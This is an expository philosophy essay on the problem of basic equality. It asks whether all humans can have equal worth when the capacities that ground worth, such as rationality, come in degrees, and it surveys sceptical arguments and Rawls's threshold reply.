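# Equal human worth and unequal capacities: the problem of basic equality

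## The claim that all humans have equal worth, and why unequal capacities threaten it

Basic equality is the claim that all humans, or nearly all, are equal in some fundamental moral property such as worth. Most modern moral and political thought assumes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002), egalitarian doctrines tend to rest on the idea that all human persons have the same fundamental worth or moral status, and libertarians who oppose any redistribution of wealth usually accept it too. In a review of the political theorist Paul Sagar's *Basic Equality*, Gilabert (2024) observes that a large majority of people now hold this idea, and that those who do not are often reluctant to deny it openly.

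Agreement that all humans have equal worth is fairly recent. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that most free members of slave-owning societies would have rejected the claim. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some humans lack the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight, and so need masters who have it.

Hardly anyone now accepts Aristotle's conclusion, but the step from unequal capacities to unequal standing still poses a problem. When philosophers try to explain why humans matter as much as they do, they usually cite capacities, such as the ability to reason, that some people have to a greater degree than others. If having some rationality gives a being worth, it is not obvious why having more would not give it more worth. The political philosopher Nikolas Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, treats this as an argument against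 any fundamental kind of equality.

### Moral status

A being has moral status (also called moral standing) if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. Someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog itself, while someone who smashes the neighbour's vase wrongs the neighbour but not the vase.

According to the philosopher David DeGrazia, a being has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. He treats the term as a convenient shorthand. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* gives it a further use, connecting the moral properties of beings with non-moral facts about them, such as what they can think or feel, and the dispute over basic equality is about this connection.

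Most people give ordinary adult humans what philosophers call full moral status and give animals less, though they disagree about how much less and which animals have any. Many include mammals, fewer include birds and fish, and only a few include insects.

### What basic equality is and is not

Equal worth does not require equal treatment. A review in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a father who gives aspirin to his sick child but not to his healthy one. He is not treating the sick child as worth more. Equal worth also does not settle who should get what. Someone can believe that a surgeon and a cleaner have equal worth and that the surgeon should earn more. Philosophers who agree about basic equality have spent decades arguing over whether justice calls for equal resources, well-being or opportunity. Others care most about relational equality, the ideal of a society whose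 members treat one another as equals. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2024) argues in *Basic and Relational Equality* that this ideal differs from basic equality but needs it as a foundation.

Equal worth is different from equal merit. Richard Arneson (1999) distinguishes earned from unearned worth in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* People earn credit or blame by what they do, and they may forfeit some of their rights through bad conduct. Unearned worth is what they have simply as persons. Someone who believes in basic equality can therefore accept that a cruel man and a kind one differ in earned worth.

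Philosophers have stated the positive claim in many ways: equal worth, equal respect, equal consideration, equal intrinsic value. Kirby's working definition leaves the choice open. On it, basic equality is true if all or nearly all humans are one another's equals in possessing some "basic moral property", whatever that property turns out to be. It is moral if having it means having moral value, or being the subject or object of duties or moral reasons. It is basic if it meets three conditions:

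- It is natural: humans come to have it through the normal course of birth, growth or maturity.
- It is inalienable: its possessor cannot easily lose it or hand it to someone else without ceasing to exist.
- It is weighty: people rarely, if ever, have good reason all things considered to act against it.

A knighthood fails all three tests, since a monarch can confer it or take it away, and neither act changes much morally. A right not to be another person's property is a much better candidate for a basic moral property. The definition is broad, so a defender of equality has to find only one basic moral property that humans share equally. But if the sceptic's argument succeeds, it counts against equality in every such property.

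In an earlier paper Kirby argued that the slogan "all humans are equals" covers at least two ideas. Equal worth means that each individual's good has the same moral significance, so a pauper's happiness counts as much as the same happiness in a millionaire. Equal authority means that nobody is by nature under anyone else's rule. A benevolent dictator who gave every subject's welfare the same weight would respect equal worth but violate equal authority. Differences in capacity threaten both ideas, though the modern debate is mostly about worth. Plato and Aristotle inferred unequal authority from unequal knowledge, holding that those who best understood the ends of life should rule the rest.

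In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron also distinguishes *continuous equality*, the claim that humans do not differ from one another in fundamental worth, from *distinctive equality*, the claim that humans do differ in fundamental worth from other animals. Continuous equality is compatible with differences in people's conditions. A child needs protection that an adult does not, and a citizen may have a vote that a foreigner lacks, but anyone could in principle be a child or a foreigner. Continuous equality is incompatible with the belief that one sort of human simply counts for more than another, as people once believed of nobles and serfs or of masters and "natural slaves".

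Waldron accepts both claims. Someone who thinks that humans and animals are all equals accepts the first claim but not the second. Accepting both is harder, because the capacities that seem to raise humans above chimpanzees also vary among humans.

### Grounds, and why they come in degrees

The *ground* of a being's moral status is the non-moral fact that explains why the being has that status. The explanation runs in only one direction. If the ability to reason grounds worth, then a woman has worth because she can reason, not the other way round. A feature that merely accompanies moral status is not its ground. Humans may be the only animals with a true chin, for example, but nobody thinks that chins explain why humans matter.

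A capacity does not do the explaining alone. On Kirby's account, a full explanation of the woman's worth needs two facts:

- She has the capacity to reason.
- Anything that has the capacity to reason has worth.

If both are true, and all or nearly all humans can reason, then all or nearly all humans have worth, but not necessarily equal worth.

Most philosophers doubt that species membership alone can make all humans equal, although relying on it would avoid any appeal to capacities. Arneson imagines visitors from another planet that look like green slime but are capable of rational, autonomous agency. It would be wrong to deny them respect merely because they belong to another species. Cases like this lead philosophers to speak of *persons*, meaning beings, human or not, that have at least a required minimum of the capacities for rational and moral agency.

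Nearly all the capacities proposed as a basis for equal worth are *scalar properties*, meaning that they come in degrees, as height does. People differ in how well they reason, how much they can control what they do, and how much empathy they have. Arneson describes a sense of justice as having two parts, a disposition to act fairly and an ability to work out what fairness requires, and a person can have more or less of either. John Rawls (1999), whose account of equality in *A Theory of Justice* builds on this capacity, grants that individuals presumably have it to varying degrees. A good will is another candidate, since a person without talents can still mean well, but the philosopher Louis Pojman replies that some people have a greater ability to will the good than others.

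Bernard Williams (2005), in *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, gives a reason to expect this result for moral capacities generally. A virtuous life draws on intelligence, sympathetic understanding and resoluteness. People also use these capacities outside morality, where everyone accepts that they vary from person to person. Immanuel Kant had avoided the difficulty by placing rational agency outside the natural world, where natural differences could not affect it. Williams thinks this solution sacrifices too much. Treating people as moral agents is above all a matter of holding them responsible for their actions, and judgements of responsibility, which also come in degrees, depend on ordinary evidence about how much rational control someone had.

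### The problem

In short form, the argument against basic equality runs as follows.

1. Humans have moral worth because of some non-moral fact about them, such as their ability to reason.
2. The most plausible facts of this kind are scalar, and humans have the properties in question to different degrees.
3. If having some of a scalar property gives a being worth, then having more of it gives a being more worth, unless there is some special reason why it should not.
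4. So humans are unequal in worth, unless someone can supply such a reason.

The third step is a presumption that Arneson calls the "pressure of reason". It can fail, but it puts the burden of proof on the defender of equality.

The invented scores below illustrate the difficulty. No one has a single scale for the capacities that make up rational and moral agency, and perhaps none is possible. In this example, the minimum score for being a person is 50.

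| Being | Capacity score | Worth compared with Ann's, if worth rose in strict proportion |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee | 30 | 0.375 |
| Ann | 80 | 1 |
| Ben | 120 | 1.5 |
| An artificial mind | 10,000 | 125 |

Most people want to say that Ann and Ben have equal worth and that both rank above the chimpanzee. But Ann is 50 points above the chimpanzee, and Ben is 40 points above Ann. Anyone who uses the 50-point gap to explain why Ann outranks the chimpanzee has to explain why the 40-point gap does not make Ben outrank Ann. The artificial mind raises the same question about the top of the scale, which no actual being has yet reached. In the simplest version of the sceptic's view, worth is strictly proportional to capacity, but even if worth rose more slowly than capacity, Ben would still have more worth than Ann.

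### How the modern problem arose

Kirby regards Spiegelberg's *A defense of human equality* (1986), first published in 1944, as the first contemporary analysis of the problem. Spiegelberg began from Friedrich Nietzsche's charge that the equality of all men is "the biggest lie ever told". He granted that people's abilities are unequal and looked for a moral respect in which they might still be equal. In 1962 Gregory Vlastos defended equal human worth and, on Kirby's reading, traced it to our humanity. In the same year Williams set out a dilemma. The claim of equality is plainly false if it means that people are equal in skill, intelligence, strength or virtue, but it looks trivial if it means only that they are all human. Williams thought the second reading more useful than it looks, because it reminds people that members of groups they mistreat also feel pain and affection. Most later writers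 start from the answer in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, which is that everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their own good is entitled to equal justice.

In *All Animals Are Equal*, the opening chapter of *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer wrote that "Equality is a moral idea, not an assertion of fact." It prescribes how people should treat human beings and does not describe them as alike. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* notes that Williams too had denied that demands for equality could rest on factual equality. But a prescription still needs a reason for covering some beings and not others. Rawls had already pressed this point against philosophers who treat equality as a mere presumption in favour of treating people alike. Singer's own answer is that the prescription covers every being with interests, including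 animals. Arneson called the task facing those who reject that answer the "Singer Problem": to find a principle that ranks humans above animals because of humans' superior cognitive capacities, yet ranks all human persons equally, however much their capacities differ.

### Who is included

Most of this debate concerns humans like Ann and Ben, who have the relevant capacities to some degree. Newborn babies do not have them yet, and some people with profound cognitive disabilities never will. These cases raise the further question of who counts as an equal. An answer to the problem about Ann and Ben may not settle this question, which is one reason careful statements of basic equality apply to "all or nearly all" humans.

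Rawls treats the potential for moral personality as enough for equality, which includes infants, but he leaves aside the case of people who permanently lack it. Waldron includes them. He applies equality to whole human lives, not to people at a particular moment, and argues that even a profoundly disabled person has organs that make sense only as developing towards speech and reason. The New York Review of Books questions whether biological function can have this moral importance, since that would imply that a deaf person is in some ethically significant sense "meant" to hear. Another objection to appeals to potential is that a sperm and an unfertilised egg together also have the potential to become an adult, and few people would give the pair full moral status.

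Philosophers disagree about whether the four-step argument fails for humans who do have the capacities, and if so, where. Some accept its conclusion and hold that worth varies with capacity. Others hold that everyone above a threshold counts equally, and defenders of a related view look for a property that people either have or lack. The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that respect for persons forbids measuring their capacities. Still others derive equality from how people treat one another, or deny that human worth is a quantity.

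## The case that worth varies with capacity

Some philosophers are content to conclude that people are unequal in worth. Others, as Lipshitz notes in *A Defense of Basic Equality* (2018), dislike that conclusion but cannot refute the argument for it. Both groups rely on the *variations objection*: if a property that comes in degrees gives a being its moral status, beings with more of the property should have more status.

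*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes the variations objection from the arbitrariness objection, which concerns where to put the minimum. Someone raising the arbitrariness objection might ask why a being needs a score of 50 to be a person when 49 is almost the same. The variations objection remains even if we accept the minimum of 50, because we still need a reason why Ann, at 80, should have the same status as Ben, at 120.

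Arneson (2014), in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, imagines that he and his neighbour get the same pleasure from a bowl of granola, and that his cat gets just as much from a bowl of kibble. On the view he finds most plausible, his neighbour's pleasure counts as much as his own, while the cat's counts for less because the cat has less capacity for rational agency. But Arneson adds that Einstein and Mother Teresa had more of this capacity than he has. If having less of it makes the cat's pleasure matter less than his, it is hard to see why his pleasure does not matter less than theirs.

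In his 1999 paper, Arneson compares theories of this kind to an imaginary morality based on height, in which tall is better than short and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. This morality is coherent, but if height determines status, someone seven feet tall should apparently rank above someone who only just reaches six. He finds the same problem in Kantian theories, which give special status to all rational agents, and in Robert Nozick's Lockean theory, which gives rights to beings who can guide their lives by an overall conception they have chosen. People have that ability to different degrees, and Arneson sees nothing in Nozick's account to rule out stronger rights for those who have more of it.

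Some moral theories avoid the problem of basic equality because they do not claim that everyone has equal status. David Gauthier derives morality from the agreements that self-interested people would find it rational to make, which may give little protection to beings with little power to help or harm others. Utilitarians can add up well-being without considering anyone's status, but their theory of well-being can still rank people. Arneson points out that if the highest intellectual achievements contribute far more to a good life than ordinary satisfactions do, a creative genius's interests will often outweigh an average person's.

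### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with the claim that moral status needs a ground. Kirby holds that a ground such as the ability to reason gives some worth to everyone who has it but leaves open how much.

A defender of equality could refuse to look for a ground for it. *The Morality of Equal Respect* (2015) holds that philosophers can only reconstruct the idea of persons as equals from the morality people already share, and cannot derive it from something more basic. In *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism*, Pojman (1991) finds other versions of this refusal. Ronald Dworkin treats a natural right to equal concern and respect as the deepest moral assumption. Kai Nielsen calls his own egalitarianism a commitment he cannot prove. Joel Feinberg thinks people who ascribe worth to every human may be expressing an attitude of respect rather than describing a property.

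Pojman replies that Dworkin should at least explain why the capacity to make plans and give justice entitles all humans, and only humans, to equal concern. Another weakness of reconstructing a shared morality is that the result depends on whose morality it is. A careful reconstruction of free Athenians' beliefs would have included the doctrine of natural slavery.

The next premise is that the plausible grounds, from rationality to a good will, come in degrees. Kirby notes that even a person's conception of the good can be more or less complete. The premise rests on observation, so a single counterexample would defeat it. Much of the recent literature consists of attempts to find one.

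The third premise is what Arneson calls the pressure of reason, the presumption that more of the ground brings more of the status. In Kirby's formulation, it applies when the ground and the moral property both come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that these are separate conditions. If rationality came in degrees but a being either had moral status or lacked it, extra rationality could not add any status. But most people who believe that humans are equals also believe that a dog has some status and a human has more. Since they accept degrees of status below the human level, they cannot easily rule out degrees among humans.

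Lipshitz uses the name *Correlationism* for the underlying assumption that a being's moral status varies with how much it has of whatever grounds that status. He finds this assumption in the work of both defenders and critics of equality. Christiano (2014) defends equal status on the basis of rationality but concedes that this basis "threatens to undermine the very coherence" of the idea.

Lipshitz also distinguishes two conclusions that a sceptic might draw. The bolder one is that people's unequal capacities show that they have unequal status. The more cautious one is that unequal capacities remove the most obvious reason for believing in equality, and since no other reason seems likely to turn up, equality is probably false. The bolder conclusion requires the pressure of reason to be sound, while the cautious one requires a survey of every other possible basis for equality and is weaker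 if the survey is incomplete.

### Pojman's version

Pojman arrives at his argument through Kant, who held that everyone is capable of a good will. Pojman objects that some people have to struggle against great odds to do their duty, others find it fairly easy, and some go well beyond it. If the ability to will the good is what gives people value, those who have more of the ability should have more value. He then generalises:

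1. Other things being equal, the more someone has of an intrinsically good thing that constitutes our essential worth, the better that person is.
2. Some property, such as rationality, freedom or wisdom, is intrinsically good and constitutes our essential worth.
3. So, other things being equal, people who have more of that property are better than people who have less.

Pojman uses "worth" to mean being worthy of respect and moral consideration, not having behaved well. He allows two exceptions to his first premise. More of a good thing may fail to make someone better if it crowds out another good, as when intellectual brilliance leaves no room for affection, or if the person uses it for evil. He does not accept the reply that rationality is a threshold trait, which gives full dignity to everyone who has it at all. He says this claim needs an argument, because a large gap between beings who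 reason and beings who do not would not show that everyone who reasons deserves equal consideration.

The weak point in this version is the word "better". Someone who reasons very well is a better reasoner, and may be a more admirable human being, but that doesn't show that her toothache matters more than another person's. Pojman reaches that conclusion by supposing that reason is *all* that makes people valuable, so nothing else could determine how much their toothaches matter. A defender of equality can accept that it is good to reason well but deny that this ability determines how much a person's pain matters.

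Pojman thinks that no secular argument for equal worth succeeds, but he does not conclude that people are unequal. He thinks the idea of equal worth belongs in a Christian worldview, in which God is the source of all value and humans have equal worth because God created them in his image. He is criticizing people who have given up that worldview but still believe in equal worth.

### What would defeat the presumption

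The presumption that more of a capacity earns a higher status holds only other things being equal, and it fails in many ordinary cases. Citizens of many countries get the vote at eighteen because people of that age are mature enough to use it, but nobody gets a second vote at forty for being more mature. A learner who passes a driving test with no faults receives the same licence as one who barely passes.

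In these cases we can explain why the extra amount makes no difference. Lawmakers want simple rules, and they have good reason to distrust officials who would grade voters by maturity. The sceptic can answer that such reasons explain only why a human institution ignores a difference. Basic moral status is not supposed to come from an institution, so the convenience of a simple rule does not explain why Ann and Ben would have it equally.

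A successful defeater therefore has to concern status itself. If the ground of status had no degrees, Kirby observes, the presumption would favour equality instead, because everyone who had the ground would have it equally. If the ground does have degrees, Arneson asks for a minimum that is not arbitrary and a plausible reason why having more than the minimum should not matter. Other philosophers look for a duty not to compare people's capacities, or deny that worth is something anyone could have more of. Anyone who makes one of these proposals accepts that a reason is owed. Pointing out that the presumption has exceptions is not enough, because one must also show that status is one of them.

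### How much inequality would follow

Suppose that no defeater exists and that worth depends on capacity alone. The pressure of reason then implies that worth rises whenever capacity rises, so Ben, with a capacity score of 120, has more worth than Ann, with a score of 80. How much more depends on the function that links worth to capacity.

Pojman writes that a valuable trait gives its possessor value in exact proportion to its quantity. The simplest function of that kind is *w* = *x*. On the alternative below, worth levels off:

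*w* = 100(1 − e^(−*x*/20))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. As *x* grows, the term e^(−*x*/20) shrinks towards zero, so worth approaches 100 but never reaches it. Each extra 20 points of capacity reduces the remaining distance to 100 by about 63 per cent.

| Being | Capacity score | Worth if *w* = *x* | Worth if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee | 30 | 30 | 77.7 |
| Ann | 80 | 80 | 98.2 |
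| Ben | 120 | 120 | 99.8 |
| An artificial mind | 10,000 | 10,000 | just under 100 |

On the proportional function, Ben has 1.5 times Ann's worth, so saving two people like Ben would be as important as saving three like Ann. On the levelling function, he has about 1.016 times her worth, so saving 62 people like Ben would be as important as saving 63 like Ann. Both functions satisfy the pressure of reason, so if worth rises with capacity, people are unequal but not necessarily very unequal. Pojman's premise that having more of the property makes a person better does not support his stronger claim that worth is exactly proportional to it.

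The proportional function also requires a scale with a natural zero. Height has one, but it is not clear that reasoning does. Without one, Ben's 1.5 depends on where the scale happens to start. If the zero point were moved up by 20, Ann would score 60 and Ben 100, and the ratio would become about 1.67 although neither of them had changed.

Whether a small difference in worth matters depends on how worth is used in a decision. If it is a weight in a large calculation, a gap of 1.6 per cent will rarely affect the result. But if Ann and Ben both need the last dose of a medicine and everything else is equal, a rule that gives the dose to whoever has more worth will always favour Ben, however small the gap. A lottery weighted by worth would be less harsh on Ann, giving Ben a 60 per cent chance on the proportional function and about 50.4 per cent on the levelling one.

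The levelling function brings Ann's worth close to Ben's, but it also raises the chimpanzee's to 79 per cent of Ann's, compared with 37.5 per cent under the proportional function. A different curve could keep the humans close together and the chimpanzee well below them. If *w* = 100/(1 + e^(−(*x* − 50)/5)), the chimpanzee's worth is 1.8, Ann's is 99.8 and Ben's is almost exactly 100. But this curve rises very steeply around a score of 50, and its defenders would have to explain why a few points of capacity make such a difference there and hardly any above 80. They would have to justify almost everything that defenders of a threshold must justify, and Ann and Ben would still not be exactly equal.

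### Husi's argument from coincidence

Stan Husi, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, argued in 2017 that people are "almost certainly" not moral equals. The qualification is deliberate. He does not think that nature or reason forbids equality, only that equality would take an extraordinary coincidence. According to UWM's *Are we truly equal?*, an article about his paper, he sets four conditions that a basis for equality would have to meet:

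- It must be significant. All adults are more than an inch tall, but nobody's moral status could depend on that.
- Everyone must have it in the same amount.
- There must be no similar property that is also significant and that people have in different amounts. Even if everyone were equally rational, differences in intelligence might still affect their worth.
- If the basis is a threshold, there must be no further threshold that matters as well. Someone who says that rationality above one level confers worth must also show that reaching a higher level adds nothing.

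Husi says that many philosophers have thought the first two conditions sufficient. His own contribution is mostly in the other two. These rest on the idea, which Lipshitz also finds in the literature, that judging moral status means taking everything relevant into account. People who are equal in one relevant respect but unequal in another are therefore not yet equals.

Suppose, for illustration, that five capacities matter, that each has ten equally common levels, and that a person's level in one has no bearing on the others. Two people picked at random match on any one capacity one time in ten, and on all five one time in 100,000. Two people who don't match could still have equal worth if one's greater empathy made up for the other's greater quickness. If worth is the total of the five levels, two random people tie about one time in 23. But basic equality requires everyone to tie, and among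 billions of people that will not happen by chance. Real capacities are correlated, which makes matches more likely than in this example, but they also vary more finely than a ten-level scale, which makes exact matches less likely.

The same arithmetic limits the argument, because adding independent capacities makes exact ties rarer but also bunches the totals more closely around their average. The typical spread (the standard deviation) is about 52 per cent of the average with one ten-level capacity, 23 per cent with five and 5 per cent with a hundred. A sceptic who lists more capacities therefore strengthens the case against exact equality, but also strengthens the case for rough equality unless the capacities tend to rise and fall together.

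People's strengths may be incommensurable, meaning too different to add up. If nobody can say whether Ann's sympathy outweighs Ben's foresight, we cannot claim that Ben ranks above Ann, but that does not make them equals. Arneson similarly observes that if the intellectual abilities of humans and other animals are incommensurable, human abilities are different but not superior. A defender of equality who relies on incommensurability may therefore also have to give up ranking humans above chimpanzees.

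Husi developed his argument in reply to his mentor George Sher, who bases equality on the fact that each person has their own consciousness. The general argument does not depend on the details of Sher's view, but it does depend on Correlationism, because equal status requires people's capacities to coincide only if status follows capacities.

### Arneson's verdict

Arneson gave the name to the pressure of reason, but he does not side with the sceptics. The title of his 2015 chapter describes basic equality as neither acceptable nor rejectable. In the draft from the year before, he writes that the best account of moral status he knows of bases it on the capacity for rational agency. On this account, beings whose capacities fall within a certain range are persons and have equal status, animals below the range have less, and creatures above it would have more. The variations objection is an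 obvious difficulty for the account, and he thinks that philosophers "lack adequate answers at present". He still recommends affirming that all persons are equal, because he finds the claim overwhelmingly plausible.

This combination is less odd than it may sound, because people are often more certain of a conclusion than of any premise in an argument against it. Someone shown a clever proof that nothing moves will still believe that things move and assume the proof contains a mistake. The variations objection relies on a presumption about how grounds relate to status, and many people are less sure of that presumption than they are that a slow learner's life matters as much as a quick learner's.

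The sceptic can reply that moral certainty has a poor record compared with certainty that things move. Many people were once sure that nobles were worth more than serfs. Confidence in equality carries more weight if it has survived criticism than if people merely grew up with it, and Arneson himself accepts that the criticism has not been answered. His verdict does not identify the mistake in the sceptic's argument, so it is best taken as a reason to keep looking for it.

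### Steinhoff's lifeboat

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff imagines that Adolf Hitler and Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and philanthropist, are in the sea beside a lifeboat whose occupant can save only one of them. The rescuer knows that Hitler will never hurt anyone again. Steinhoff thinks it obvious that the rescuer should save Schweitzer, and he thinks egalitarians would have to recommend tossing a coin.

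Waldron replied in *One Another's Equals* that people who believe in basic equality can still denounce Hitler, punish him or use force to stop him. Steinhoff (2019), in *Waldron on the “Basic Equality” of Hitler and Schweitzer*, answers that none of this is relevant to the rescue case. No harm is left to prevent, and the rescuer need not be punishing anyone. Someone who saved Schweitzer and let a cat drown would not be punishing the cat, but observers would infer that the rescuer thought Schweitzer's life more valuable.

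Steinhoff then raises a better objection to his own argument. Perhaps Hitler has forfeited his right to life through his crimes, and Schweitzer has not. The rescuer could then favour Schweitzer because of his rights, without supposing that his life has more worth. Steinhoff says that Waldron cannot use this explanation, because Waldron bases equal basic rights on equal worth, so a great difference in rights should reflect a difference in worth. To answer those who don't share Waldron's view, Steinhoff changes the example so that Schweitzer waives his right to be saved and tells the rescuer to toss the coin. Neither man now has a relevant right, yet the case for saving Schweitzer seems even stronger. Steinhoff concludes that only unequal worth can explain why.

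Another explanation is that Schweitzer deserves more. In Arneson's terms, the two men differ in earned worth, and Arneson allows that good conduct may make it more valuable for someone's life to go well. Basic equality requires only that the same conduct have the same effect for everyone. If Hitler had lived Schweitzer's life and Schweitzer had lived Hitler's, the rescuer should have made the opposite choice. Steinhoff's revised story fits this explanation well, because in it one more generous act strengthens Schweitzer's claim.

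The lifeboat case also does little to support the view that worth varies with *capacity*. Hitler could plan, deliberate and understand reasons, so he might well score higher on a scale of rational agency than many kind and harmless people. A strict capacity view would then give him greater worth than them. Pojman's exception for goods used for evil purposes softens this result, but only by making worth depend on conduct as well. Steinhoff's judgement about Schweitzer and the variations objection are both arguments against equal worth, but they imply different rankings of people.

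### Rights without equality

Someone who rejects equal worth can still hold that every person has worth, and that those who rank below others may be owed a great deal. Steinhoff points out that a ten-dollar bill has value even though a hundred-dollar bill has more. He also thinks that it is wrong to kill a cat for fun, even though he believes cats have no rights.

Sceptics can go further and accept rights that belong to everyone. "Everyone has a right not to be tortured" does not compare one person with another. It could be true of beings whose status differed widely, as a law against cruelty can protect both horses and mice. *Human rights and equality* applies this point to international human rights law. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had argued that this system expresses a robust commitment to equal status because it gives everyone rights with the same content and weight, obliges states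 to make them effective, guarantees equality before the law and forbids discrimination by race and gender. *Human rights and equality* replies that most of these features amount to formal equality, the requirement to treat like cases alike. It borrows David Miller's example of a right to a chicken in the pot every Sunday, which everyone could have in a society that was otherwise full of inequality.

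Sceptics do not have to defend racism either. According to UWM, Husi agrees with egalitarians that white supremacy is nonsense. Egalitarians reject it because all people are moral equals, while Husi rejects it because race has nothing to do with whatever might determine a person's worth, and so fails his requirement of significance. Sceptics can also support more equal incomes. In *On Inequality*, Harry Frankfurt denied that economic equality matters in itself but supported many efforts to reduce inequality, because greater equality often helps a society reach its other goals.

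Waldron doubts that these commitments can be sustained without basic equality. He holds that basic equality grounds people's basic rights and limits what a state may do even to terrorists, because it forbids anyone to think of a human being as subhuman. Steinhoff is right that limits on treatment do not always depend on equality, since most people accept limits on how they may treat animals they regard as lower. But Waldron's reply is stronger when rights conflict or are costly to protect. If the strength of a right depends on capacity, Ann and Ben can both have a right to life, yet Ben's can prevail whenever both need a hospital's only bed. *The Basis of Equality* takes treating people as equals to mean treating them as neither superior nor inferior to one another. Giving everyone the same rights does not ensure such treatment if those rights are stronger for some people than for others.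 *Human rights and equality* itself leaves open whether equal rights would be enough for basic equality.

The sceptic's case against racism has a similar limit. The sceptic rejects the supremacist's ranking because skin colour is the wrong ground, not because ranking people is wrong. Husi can therefore condemn every actual racist doctrine, but he cannot object on egalitarian grounds to a society that ranked individuals by a property that did matter. Such a society would not be racist, but it might put people with intellectual disabilities last in every competition for care. A sceptic who finds this intolerable needs some other principle, such as a guaranteed minimum or special concern for the badly off. These principles could protect disabled people well, but they would not justify telling a disabled person that she counts for as much as anyone else.

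### Equality as the default

Some defenders of equality try to shift the burden of proof. They say people should be treated alike unless someone gives a reason for treating them differently. Williams held that differences in treatment require some general reason. On this view, Ann and Ben should count equally until someone shows that Ben's extra 40 points make him matter more.

Pojman wrote in a later essay that inegalitarians do claim to have a reason, namely that people are of unequal worth. Alone, this assumes what it needs to prove. The sceptic can make it an argument by adding that people's worth comes from reasoning and that they differ in how well they reason. The default of equality applies only until someone produces a relevant difference, and defenders of equality who base worth on reasoning will have trouble calling differences in reasoning irrelevant.

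The default also has no natural boundary. *Human rights and equality* notes that the principle of treating like cases alike leaves open which likenesses matter. Without a further assumption, the default would cover the chimpanzee as well as Ann. A defender who excludes the chimpanzee because it scores only 30 has accepted that capacity can affect status, and the sceptic will ask why it doesn't do so between 80 and 120.

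A more modest version appeals to ignorance. Nobody can measure the capacities that matter, and officials who tried would make mistakes and abuse their power, so everyone does better to treat people as equals. This is a strong argument about policy, and most sceptics could accept it. Lipshitz tests whether it captures what people believe. In his imaginary city of Knowersville, philosophers have discovered the true ground of moral status, P, and a cheap, painless chip measures it accurately. Professor Rush proposes allocating votes, rescue from danger and places in the best schools and hospitals by P score. Some citizens say they will emigrate if the plan goes through, although they cannot find the error in it. With the chip in use, neither ignorance nor the cost of measurement gives them a reason to leave. Anyone who would leave with them must believe that differences in P do not justify the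 plan even when everyone knows them exactly.

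## The case for a threshold above which everyone counts equally

A defender of equality can accept that people's worth depends on capacities they have to different degrees, and still hold that everyone with enough of these capacities counts equally. The best-known version of this reply is in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls asks which features of human beings entitle them to justice.

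### Rawls's minimum

Rawls argues that justice is due to *moral persons*, who have what he calls the two moral powers. One is the capacity for a conception of one's own good, expressed in a rational plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. A person needs only a minimum of each. Rawls thinks this requirement is "not at all stringent", and that no race or recognised group of human beings fails to meet it. Everyone who meets it has a claim to the same basic liberties.

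Some people have far more than the minimum. A woman with a keen sense of justice may make a good judge because she applies principles skilfully and argues cases well. Rawls calls such skill "a natural asset like any other ability". She may enjoy the benefits of her office, subject to his difference principle, which allows inequalities only when they benefit the worst off. But she has the same basic rights as a litigant who can barely follow her reasoning.

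The minimum defines a *range property*, an all-or-nothing property that something has when its degree of some scalar property falls within a set range. Rawls's example is the property of being inside a circle. Points inside the circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, Columbus is in the middle of Ohio and Cincinnati is just across the river from Kentucky, but both are equally in Ohio.

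On the invented capacity scale, with the minimum at 50, the range property gives a step function:

*s*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is below 50, and *s*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is 50 or more.

| Being | Capacity score | Claim to equal justice, *s* |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee | 30 | 0 |
| Ann | 80 | 1 |
| Ben | 120 | 1 |
| An artificial mind | 10,000 | 1 |

Rawls thinks people still have duties of compassion and humanity toward animals such as the chimpanzee, which gets a 0, because animals can feel pleasure and pain. Those duties lie outside his theory. If the artificial mind has both moral powers, it gets the same 1 as Ann, because the range has a minimum but no maximum.

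Rawls also suggests that people expect unequal capacities to lead to unequal rights because they take for granted a theory on which we should maximise something. If the aim is to produce as much satisfaction as possible, then people's productivity and capacity for satisfaction matter, and reaching the highest total may require giving some people more rights than others. Rawls's own theory has no total to maximise, so it gives nobody a reason to look for such differences.

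### The missing explanation

A defender of the threshold has to explain why capacity should make all the difference between 49 and 50 and none between 50 and 10,000, the same question Arneson raised about his morality of height. In *The Basis of Equality*, the philosopher Geoffrey Cupit calls the appeal to a threshold "wholly ad hoc". He asks where it gets its force, and why passing it should fix our status while anything beyond the minimum is "entirely redundant".

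Christiano argues in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism* that, with a genuine threshold, the difference in capacity would be huge between beings below it and beings at it, but negligible between beings at it and beings well beyond it. He finds that Rawls defends neither claim.

### Capacity as luck

Rawls hints at an explanation when he criticises the rival view that society should make the same proportionate contribution to each person's best possible life. He says this view could give gifted people stronger claims on resources, so the strength of claims would depend on "contingencies that are arbitrary from a moral point of view". Christiano likewise suggests that differences in rational capacity may be like differences in natural talent, which are arbitrary grounds for giving people different prospects in life.

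Ben did nothing to earn his extra 40 points, just as people do nothing to earn their race or sex. Nobody should rank people by race or sex, so nobody should rank them by capacity above the minimum either. Floris (2023) calls this the contingency argument in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*.

The comparison with race is weak because Ben's extra rationality, unlike race, is more of what is supposed to give Ann her worth. The argument therefore has to rely on luck alone, and Floris objects that luck is not enough. Ann did nothing to earn her first 50 points. If luck makes the gap between 80 and 120 irrelevant, it should also make the gap between 30 and 80 irrelevant, and then the chimpanzee counts as much as she does. Rawls writes that having or lacking the capacity for a sense of justice is "the only contingency which is decisive", but Floris points out that he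 does not explain why.

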